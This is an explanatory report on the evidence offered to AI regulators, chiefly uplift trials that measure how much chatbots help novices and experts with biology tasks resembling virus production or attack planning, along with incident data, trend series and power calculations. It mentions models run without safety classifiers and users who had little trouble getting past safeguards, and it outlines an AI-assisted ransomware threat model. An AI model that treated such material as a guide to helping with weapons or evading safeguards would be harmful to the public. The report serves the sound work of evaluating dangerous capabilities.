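# Uplift trials, incident data and trend series as evidence for AI regulation

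## What kinds of evidence are regulators offered, and for which decisions?

The European Union, South Korea and California have all recently passed laws governing how companies build, release and run AI systems. Much of the debate now concerns general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing code and answering scientific questions. Lawmakers considering a new rule want to know how much harm these systems could do. They can study past cases of fraud, but there is no comparable record of biological attacks carried out with AI help, so they have to reason from other material. Researchers, companies and officials mostly bring them three kinds of evidence: uplift trials, incident data and trend series.

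Uplift is the change in what people can do when they have an AI system. An uplift trial measures it by randomly assigning people to work with or without one and comparing how well they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use only the ordinary internet, and the rest could also use leading AI chatbots.

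The word "uplift" has other uses, which can confuse readers who move between documents. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to running such experiments, contrasts several. The research institute RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for the help that bad actors might get from AI, and OpenAI uses it for the difference between one version of a model and the next.

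Incident data are records of events in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses a machine-learning model to scan news reports for AI incidents and compile the information in them about the size of the harm. Other fields have long kept similar records, and US agencies collect reports of aircraft incidents and of illness after vaccination. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the purposes of collecting incident data: finding causes, holding people to account and preventing a recurrence.

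A trend series repeats the same measurement of AI capability or computing power over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped prepare for governments, tracks the length of the programming tasks that AI agents can reliably complete. A task's length is the time a human programmer would need for it. A system's time horizon is the task length it can complete at a stated success rate. Other series track inputs to a model, such as its training cost or the amount of computation used.

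### From capability to harm

A model that can write malicious software causes harm only if someone obtains it, gets useful work out of it, decides to attack and succeeds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* about the safety policies of the leading AI companies, which require extra safeguards once a model's capabilities pass set limits. They argue that capabilities are only the source of risk, and that an analysis of capabilities alone leaves out who the attackers are, whom they choose to attack and how the damage occurs.

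A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sketches one in which criminal groups with moderate resources attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The groups use AI to harvest email addresses, generate the malicious software and write convincing messages that trick employees into opening it. The table divides this scenario into four links and lists the evidence that bears most directly on each.

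| Link in the chain | In the ransomware case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | In a test, the model writes working malicious software | Trend series |
| What a person can do with it | A group with the model prepares a better attack than it could with a search engine | Uplift trials |
| An attempt | The group sends its messages to a firm | None of the three directly |
| Harm | The firm loses its files, or pays | Incident data |

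Data series on computing power track an input to capability, so they come one step before the top row. The gap in the third row matters a good deal. Incident records include an attempt only if somebody notices and reports it, and volunteers in an experiment have no victims to choose. Murray and colleagues fill such gaps with structured expert judgement, in which specialists follow a fixed procedure to give a best estimate and a range for each unknown quantity.

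They also put the chain into arithmetic. In their model of an attack, four quantities determine the harm:

expected yearly harm = N × A × P × D

Here N is the number of actors who mount this type of attack, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from each success. As an invented example, suppose 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. That gives 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $2 million of damage. If an AI system raises the success rate to 3 percent, the damage rises to $3 million. If it also makes the crime easy enough to attract 20 more groups, the damage rises to $6 million. A good uplift trial could help to estimate the increase from 2 to 3 percent, but would provide no information about the 20 new groups. Murray and colleagues use ranges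 instead of single numbers and simulate many combinations to produce a spread of possible losses.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed evaluating AI in three layers: the capability of the system, its interaction with people, and its effect on wider systems such as the economy or public debate. In their example of misinformation, tests can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether readers believe those statements depends on who they are and how the product presents them, and any effect on public trust also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. They regard capability tests as a necessary but insufficient early indicator of harm.

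The four links fit deliberate misuse best. An accident has no attacker, and ordinary use takes the place of the attempt. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse effects that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

### Control groups, external validity and exposure

If 30 of 100 people complete a dangerous task with an AI system, researchers can't tell how much the system helped without estimating how many would have succeeded without it. They get that estimate from a control group, whose members attempt the task without the system. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups should be alike on average in skill and motivation. They can then attribute a difference in results to the AI system, after allowing for chance variation.

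The resources allowed to the control group affect what an uplift trial measures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, notes that researchers often allow the control group basic internet access. The trial then compares AI with a search engine, which is a more demanding comparison than AI with nothing. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend that policymakers consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what society already accepts from earlier technologies.

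A well-run trial can still lack external validity, meaning that its result may not hold for people, models and settings other than those studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a trial that uses one model version, a narrow task and participants experienced with AI tools. Its findings may not apply to a newer model, another task or less experienced users. The guide recommends that researchers state the population, kind of AI access, outcome and period with every finding, and that readers treat a single trial as information about one configuration. This usually matters to regulators because the people a rule is meant to stop are unlikely to volunteer for a study, and a newer model may be on sale by the time the rule takes effect.

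Incident data come from real use rather than an artificial experiment, but raw counts are hard to interpret. More incidents may mean that AI has become more dangerous, or only that more people use it. A rate accounts for this by dividing the number of incidents by exposure, which is the amount of use or the number of people affected. If a product causes 100 incidents among 10 million users in one year and 200 among 40 million in the next, the count doubles but the rate falls from ten per million users to five. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that without this context, incident reports will probably lead people to believe that AI is becoming more dangerous when it is becoming more common.

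Aviation regulators can express failure rates per flight hour. Murray and colleagues note that the US aviation authority requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight to occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI has no agreed equivalent of the flight hour, and even the developer of a model that anyone can download may not know how many people use it. The count of incidents is also uncertain because organisations define and classify them differently, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* identifies as an obstacle to comparison.

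### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety managers in other industries sort measurements by when they become available. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes lagging indicators as measures of events that have already occurred, such as the number or rate of injuries. Leading indicators can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. In a factory, the number of crushed hands is a lagging indicator, and the share of machines with a working guard is a leading one.

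Incident data are lagging indicators, because they become available only after people have been harmed. Trend series and uplift trials can serve as leading indicators, because researchers can measure a capability, or the help people get from it, before anyone has used it to do damage. However, someone must then argue that the capability or help will lead to harm. With incident data, the harm itself is usually not in dispute, though AI's part in it may be.

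### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues build their report around this problem of timing, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If policymakers act early, on limited evidence, they may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, which can become entrenched. Waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. An earlier edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, also said that waiting could make some risks impossible to reduce if capabilities leap suddenly.

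The 2026 report traces the dilemma to two causes. First, researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. Second, developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose and how their models did in internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. A major law also usually takes years to draft and put into effect, while the best systems improve from month to month. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it leaves open how much evidence a government should wait for.

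### Five regulatory questions

"Is AI dangerous?" is too broad a question for any of this evidence. Officials and courts face narrower ones, and the usefulness of a trial, a record or a trend depends on which of them is on the table:

1. Does a risk merit a rule now?
2. Which developers and systems should the rule cover?
3. What measurement or event should trigger a duty?
4. Did a particular system cause a particular harm?
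5. Is a rule working?

Whether to regulate a risk now or wait depends on the size of the danger and the consequences of delay. The available evidence varies greatly by subject. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence-based policy should include such predictions alongside observed harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

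A legislature that decides to act must say who has to comply, usually by setting a threshold above which heavier obligations apply. Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by whether they measure the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used in development (computing power), the model (its score on a test of hacking ability) or the model's impact (its number of users). The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations.

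What triggers a duty is a separate choice from whom the law covers, even where the same number serves for both. A law might cover every large developer but require stronger security only when a model passes some further test. Several companies have voluntary policies of this form, committing to tighten security and monitor use if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction. An event can also be a trigger, as when a serious incident creates a duty to report it within a set time. A trigger has to be known by the time the duty applies. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a developer can estimate training computation before training begins, can obtain test results only once the model exists, and can learn its effect on society only after release. A rule about how to select training data therefore cannot sensibly depend on the number of users.

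These choices of scope and trigger are central to licensing, which requires a developer to satisfy a rule before training or releasing a system. Liability, a duty to pay for harm after it has happened, requires a court to consider whether one defendant caused one injury, but an uplift trial gives an average over a group of people. Bengio and colleagues write that harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, and that model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

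To judge whether a rule is working, a government would ideally compare the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without the rule. It rarely has a control group, because a law usually applies to everyone in its scope at once. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered the new requirements in the European Union, South Korea and California too recent for anyone to assess their effect in detail. Incident counts need particular care because a new reporting duty can raise them even if the number of harmful events stays the same.

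## How is an uplift trial run, and what have the biology trials found?

In early 2025, AI models began to outscore biologists on written tests of biology. Luca Righetti of METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. A written test cannot show whether a beginner with such a model can carry out an experiment. Righetti and the research nonprofit Active Site therefore ran the eight-week laboratory trial mentioned earlier, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The trial was the largest and longest of its kind, and its design illustrates the choices any uplift trial involves.

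### Designing the trial

Researchers first need a threat model, because it determines who should take part, what they should attempt and what help they may have. Hong and colleagues chose a novice who tries to learn laboratory skills with no expert to ask. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and discusses how the choice of threat changes the measurement. If the threat is a lone amateur with poor supplies, it may be enough to record whether participants finish a procedure. If it is an attacker who needs a certain quantity of a substance, researchers would measure how much of a harmless substitute participants can make.

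The tasks have to resemble the dangerous activity without being dangerous. Participants in the Cambridge trial attempted five: micropipetting (moving tiny amounts of liquid accurately), cell culture (keeping human cells alive), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and RNA quantification. Hong and colleagues treated cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core of making a virus. The virus was harmless and could not copy itself unaided. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Unlike a real attacker, they did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory.

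Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a procedure so difficult that almost nobody in the control group can complete it, because if most people succeed without AI, the AI group has little room to do better. They suggest dividing the procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. Hong and colleagues followed the second suggestion only in part. Participants could work on several tasks in parallel but had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production.

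The team advertised for participants around Boston at universities, on social media and at community events. They accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of the 153 participants, 81 percent were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so "novice" here usually means a science student who has not worked in a laboratory. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before learning which group they would join.

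An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The statistician's program used a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can check that nobody manipulated the assignment. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all, and the two groups worked in separate rooms.

The control group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post questions, and firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, beginning with the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help a novice without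 those filters, which may be more help than an ordinary customer would get.

Secret AI use by the control group and model updates during the study can both blur the comparison, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. In the Cambridge trial, four members of the control group admitted occasional use of AI tools, but excluding them changed no conclusion. The guide recommends fixing the model version. Hong and colleagues instead gave the AI group new models as they came out, including GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. This is closer to how people really use AI, but the result applies to a changing mixture of models.

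Participants inevitably knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people scoring their work were blinded, meaning they did not know which group it came from. Two coordinators with no role in the scoring collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together. Staff then judged each sample against a fixed standard, such as the share of cells still alive, so a scorer who expected AI to help had little opportunity to favor the chatbot group.

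Before the first session, Hong and colleagues also registered their primary outcome, the single result by which researchers agree to judge a trial, on a public website. They chose the share of people who succeeded at all three core tasks, because they reasoned that someone who fails at any one of them cannot make a virus. Registration guards against mistaking chance results for real effects. A trial with five tasks, several stages in each and measures of speed allows dozens of comparisons. If researchers make 20 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, they should expect about one to look significant even if AI has no effect.

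After the sessions ended, the team lowered the planned standard for success in virus production because it had given participants too little material to meet the original one. It also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. The team made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew which group each participant was in, so it could not have chosen them to favour either group.

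The main analysis counted all 153 people in their assigned groups, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. Dropping those 25 could undo the balance that random assignment creates, for example if AI kept weaker participants from giving up.

### What the laboratory trial found

Few people in either group completed the core sequence. The table gives the success rates that Hong and colleagues and Active Site published.

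| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the bottom row, four of the 77 people with AI finished, as did five of the 76 without it. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The method used to calculate such an interval would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter, or multiplying it by more than two and a half. So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the result,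 giving a ratio of 1.18.

The P value for this comparison was 0.759, far above the 0.05 limit that Hong and colleagues had set for calling a difference statistically significant. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76 percent of the time. This does not mean there is a 76 percent chance that AI does not help. The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect reliably.

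The outcome still surprised many people. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, who predicted the results before seeing them. Hong and colleagues report that the predicted success rates were 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. METR reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards. Righetti also values the trial for measuring how well novices do with the internet alone, which had been a major point of disagreement.

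Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit. The AI group's success rate was a quarter higher (a risk ratio of 1.25), with a P value of 0.059, just above the threshold for significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of the control group, and the P value fell to 0.025. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. These results suggest a real effect on this task, but they call for some caution because cell culture was a secondary outcome and one of four tasks that the team tested separately without tightening the threshold to account for multiple tests. The 128 were also no longer two randomly formed groups, since people chose whether to keep attending.

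#### The pooled estimate

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions about what effects are plausible and updates them with the data. The model allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. It gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind, meaning that the success rate with AI would be 42 percent higher than without it. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the primary result only by coincidence.) Unlike a confidence interval, a 95 percent credible interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value, if the model and its assumptions are right. On the same assumptions, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 percent. For the three core tasks together, the estimated risk ratio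 was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The pooled estimate uses more of the data than the primary outcome, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the method after the trial. People who already know their results can settle on an analysis that shows an effect without meaning to mislead, and another team might have combined the tasks differently. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing among several models based on how well each predicted data left out of the calculation, and the other models gave similar pooled estimates. The estimate also draws much of its information from tasks at which many people succeeded, so it is better evidence about work like cell culture than about the steps where nearly everyone failed.

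A reasonable reading is that a very large benefit was unlikely with the models and users of mid-2025, but a modest one was more likely than not. The registered outcome alone would not support the conclusion about a modest benefit.

#### Progress and use

Because 94 percent of people failed, success or failure was a crude measure, so the team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead on all except the final step of molecular cloning. Hong and colleagues also modeled how far each person got, and estimated the probability that AI helped people to advance at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. They suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but the trial ended after eight weeks, and nobody has followed such participants for longer.

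The trial's records help explain the small effect. Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later traced this problem through the participants' conversations. Heavier users of AI were not significantly more successful at cell culture than lighter users.

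### Novices at a computer

A second trial, also published in February 2026, had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on difficult biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. The problems came from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The AI group could use models of the same generation as those in the Cambridge laboratory, and the control group could use the internet but not AI.

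The researchers randomly assigned 47 participants, who could program and had backgrounds in science or engineering, to work either with AI or without it. The other ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated, doing one task with AI and the next without it. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes differences in ability between people, although something learned with AI may carry over to the next task.

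Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The number needs some care. They also give the underlying accuracy as about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, and 17 divided by 5 is only 3.4. The likely explanation is that 4.16 is an odds ratio, since that is how they label the interval. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

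- without AI: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053
- with AI: 0.17 ÷ 0.83 = 0.205

The second figure is about 3.9 times the first, and rounding could account for the rest. Accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high with AI, a difference of 12 percentage points. The effect is large on either scale, although people with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

The AI group did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, they scored 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for the control group and 22.2 percent for experts working without AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The AI group did not do better on a long virology problem for which the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper.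 Having that paper probably removed much of the advantage of using an AI that can find and summarise research.

Safeguards did not seem to hinder people much. Nearly 90 percent of the AI group gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, compares this trial with the one in Cambridge and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. There is good reason to expect this, because a participant at a computer can submit the model's answer as their own, while someone in a laboratory still has to do physical tasks such as keeping cells alive. In the AI group, 80.5 percent said that they had obtained direct answers to key questions. On several benchmarks, the models scored higher alone than when novices used them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the models scored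 60.5 percent alone, while novices using AI scored 42.2 percent.

But the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 is a poor measure of the difference between digital and physical work, because one is an odds ratio and the other a risk ratio, and the two trials used different tasks, participants and scoring. A better test would have the same people plan an experiment on a computer and then carry it out.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

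Romero-Severson and colleagues had run a much smaller trial that was closer to the Cambridge design. Over three days, ten employees of the laboratory who had never done this kind of work tried to insert a gene into bacteria and have the bacteria produce a protein, a common exercise in biological research. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

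Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Under the type of test that Hong and colleagues used, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur about one time in four even if AI had no effect. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper gives three for the control group but describes only one additional success, which would make two. Staff also helped people who were stuck, so the success rates do not show what participants could have done alone.

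Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation and success is hard to measure. They therefore don't regard the lack of statistical power as a flaw that a bigger budget should fix. They would rather have researchers watch a procedure closely, record what happens at each stage and find out how the AI helps or hinders. By observing early trials this way, they found that a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model corrected that problem, but its answers were often so long that they slowed people down.

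This kind of detail helps a developer place a safeguard where it will stop an attacker without obstructing a student, but it is less useful to an official deciding whether the AI's help is large enough to justify a rule. An observer can see an AI model give bad advice, but needs a control group of reasonable size to know whether people without the model would have made worse mistakes. One trial can use both approaches. Hong and colleagues registered a formal test and also recorded progress step by step, and the step-by-step record was more informative.

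### Trials that ask for a plan

In most other biology trials, participants have written a plan or protocol, which is quicker and safer than laboratory work. In one of the early trials, from 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with an AI model and the internet and others with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists 15 teams and no significant uplift (P = 0.64) for this trial. The models had their normal safeguards and sometimes refused to answer.

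OpenAI ran a study in the same year of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest.

By 2025, Anthropic was reporting larger effects. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the company gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* gives the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude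 Sonnet 4. These ratios compare graded plans and do not measure how much more likely people became to produce a weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven developers lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published its own study the year before.

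#### Trials with experts

Anthropic then ran trials with people who had more training. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model's tests, includes results from a virology uplift trial. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial of this type more fully. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons to spend up to 16 hours writing a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

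The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten people who used the earlier Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and ten who used the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than a control group of six people with only the internet. However, nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

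People using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using its predecessor, which is a reason to be cautious about ranking the three models from such small groups. Anthropic notes that conditions differed, with participants given four days in the older trial and three in the newer ones. The score is also hard to convert into risk. A protocol with four critical failures and one with seven both fail, but the first may be easier for a knowledgeable person to repair.

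In a companion exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Anthropic calls it an uplift trial, but all ten had the model, so expert graders had to judge the amount of uplift without a control group. The graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

#### Trials since May 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes several newer exercises. In one, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three with the internet alone. The card reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, but with only three people in that group, chance could strongly affect the result. In another exercise, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, planned biological attacks. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical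 gaps.

In a defensive task, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, designed ways to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outscored all the pairs with one, which suggests that the model made up for their lack of specialist knowledge. The pairs did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No pair worked without AI, so the time saving is an expert estimate rather than a measured difference.

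Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, with two specialist and three generalist pairs. This time the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. The change in order matters little with so few pairs. Both rounds are consistent with AI closing much of the gap between a generalist and a specialist on paper. Anthropic also says in the September card that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment.

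The newest trial, from November 2026, instead compared two AI models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small study in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Reflection's Beam model or a competing model, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable protocol would need. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was far from the rest. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

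That conclusion is stronger than the design can support. Comparing two AI models can show whether releasing the second adds to the danger from the first, which is a sensible question for a company about to release one, but not how either compares with a search engine. A small study that finds no significant difference is also weak evidence that two models are equally helpful. Baselines vary elsewhere too. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic defined uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Reflection did no laboratory work in this study, but it has begun the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

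## What can an uplift trial not tell a regulator?

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Anyone basing a decision on a null result should check the trial's power first, which takes only a short calculation when the trial compares two success rates.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

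Call the success rate without AI p₁ and the success rate with AI p₂. The number of people needed in each group, n, is approximately:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

At the 5 percent level, the value of a is 1.645 for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, and 1.96 for a two-sided test, which can also detect that AI made people perform worse. The value of b is 0.842 for the usual target of 80 percent power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two groups, and the last term is the square of the difference that researchers hope to detect. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

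In the Cambridge laboratory trial, 6.6 percent of the control group completed all three core tasks. If AI doubled that rate to 13.2 percent, the term in brackets would be 0.176 and the squared difference 0.00436. A one-sided test would need 6.18 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 250 people in each group. A two-sided test would need about 320.

With groups of 77 and 76, as Hong and colleagues had, a true difference between 6.6 and 13.2 percent is only 1.37 times the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the result. A one-sided test requires an observed difference of at least 1.645 standard errors, which the trial would have a 39 percent chance of reaching. The table repeats this calculation for other pairs of success rates.

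| Without AI | With AI | Origin of the figures | People per group for 80% power | Power with 76 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 13.2% | Observed control rate, doubled | 250 | 39% |
| 6.6% | 27% | Observed control rate, forecast AI rate | 40 | 97% |
| 12% | 27% | Both rates as forecast | 85 | 77% |
| 18.8% | 40.4% | Planning assumptions for the trial | 50 | 91% |

The formula's results are fairly close to the published figures. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group for 90 percent power, and the formula gives 72. When they later recalculated the power from the control group's actual results, they found 36 percent if AI doubled the odds of success and 73 percent if it tripled them, compared with 34 and 67 percent from the formula. The exact test they used to judge the trial is stricter than the formula assumes when successes are rare, so the last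 column of the table somewhat overstates the power. For a rise from 6.6 to 27 percent, about 95 percent is a fairer estimate.

A trial of this size would therefore miss a true doubling at least six times in ten, but it would rarely miss a rise to the 27 percent forecasters expected. Its result is strong evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a doubling.

After consulting experts and running pilot tests, the team had good reason to think that 150 people would be enough, but the work proved much harder for novices than either source had suggested. A trial needs more people when success rates are low. Detecting a doubling takes about 70 people per group if the starting rate is 18.8 percent, and about 1,800 if it is 1 percent. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise choosing a procedure that almost nobody can complete unaided. That suits a search for a big jump,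 from almost nobody to one person in five, but a trial of ordinary size would probably miss a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent.

One remedy is to measure success on single tasks and their parts, as well as on the whole sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that success rates on these smaller measures were closer to 50 percent, which made differences easier to detect. But finishing one part is less direct evidence that someone could complete the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, to estimate the control group's success rate realistically, or longer trials, to give more people time to finish.

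Regulators can also help by deciding in advance how large an effect would matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, although written mainly for reports on benchmarks, asks developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. A regulator could ask for the same in a trial. A trial with 150 people is too small to settle whether a rule is justified if the threshold is a 13 percent success rate among novices, but large enough if the threshold is near 27 percent.

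### Results that age

In November 2026, more than a year after the trial ended, Rodriguez and colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a reanalysis suggesting that some of the obstacles participants faced had since disappeared.

The researchers used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what the AI group had done in the molecular cloning task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. This requires reading and comparing sequences, which a chatbot should be well placed to help with.

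In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded at the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the correct ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted according to what each person used in their last attempt:

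- 77 people were in the AI group.
- 60 requested materials.
- 33 used the right pieces of DNA.
- 29 of those also used a method that could work.
- 12 of those succeeded.

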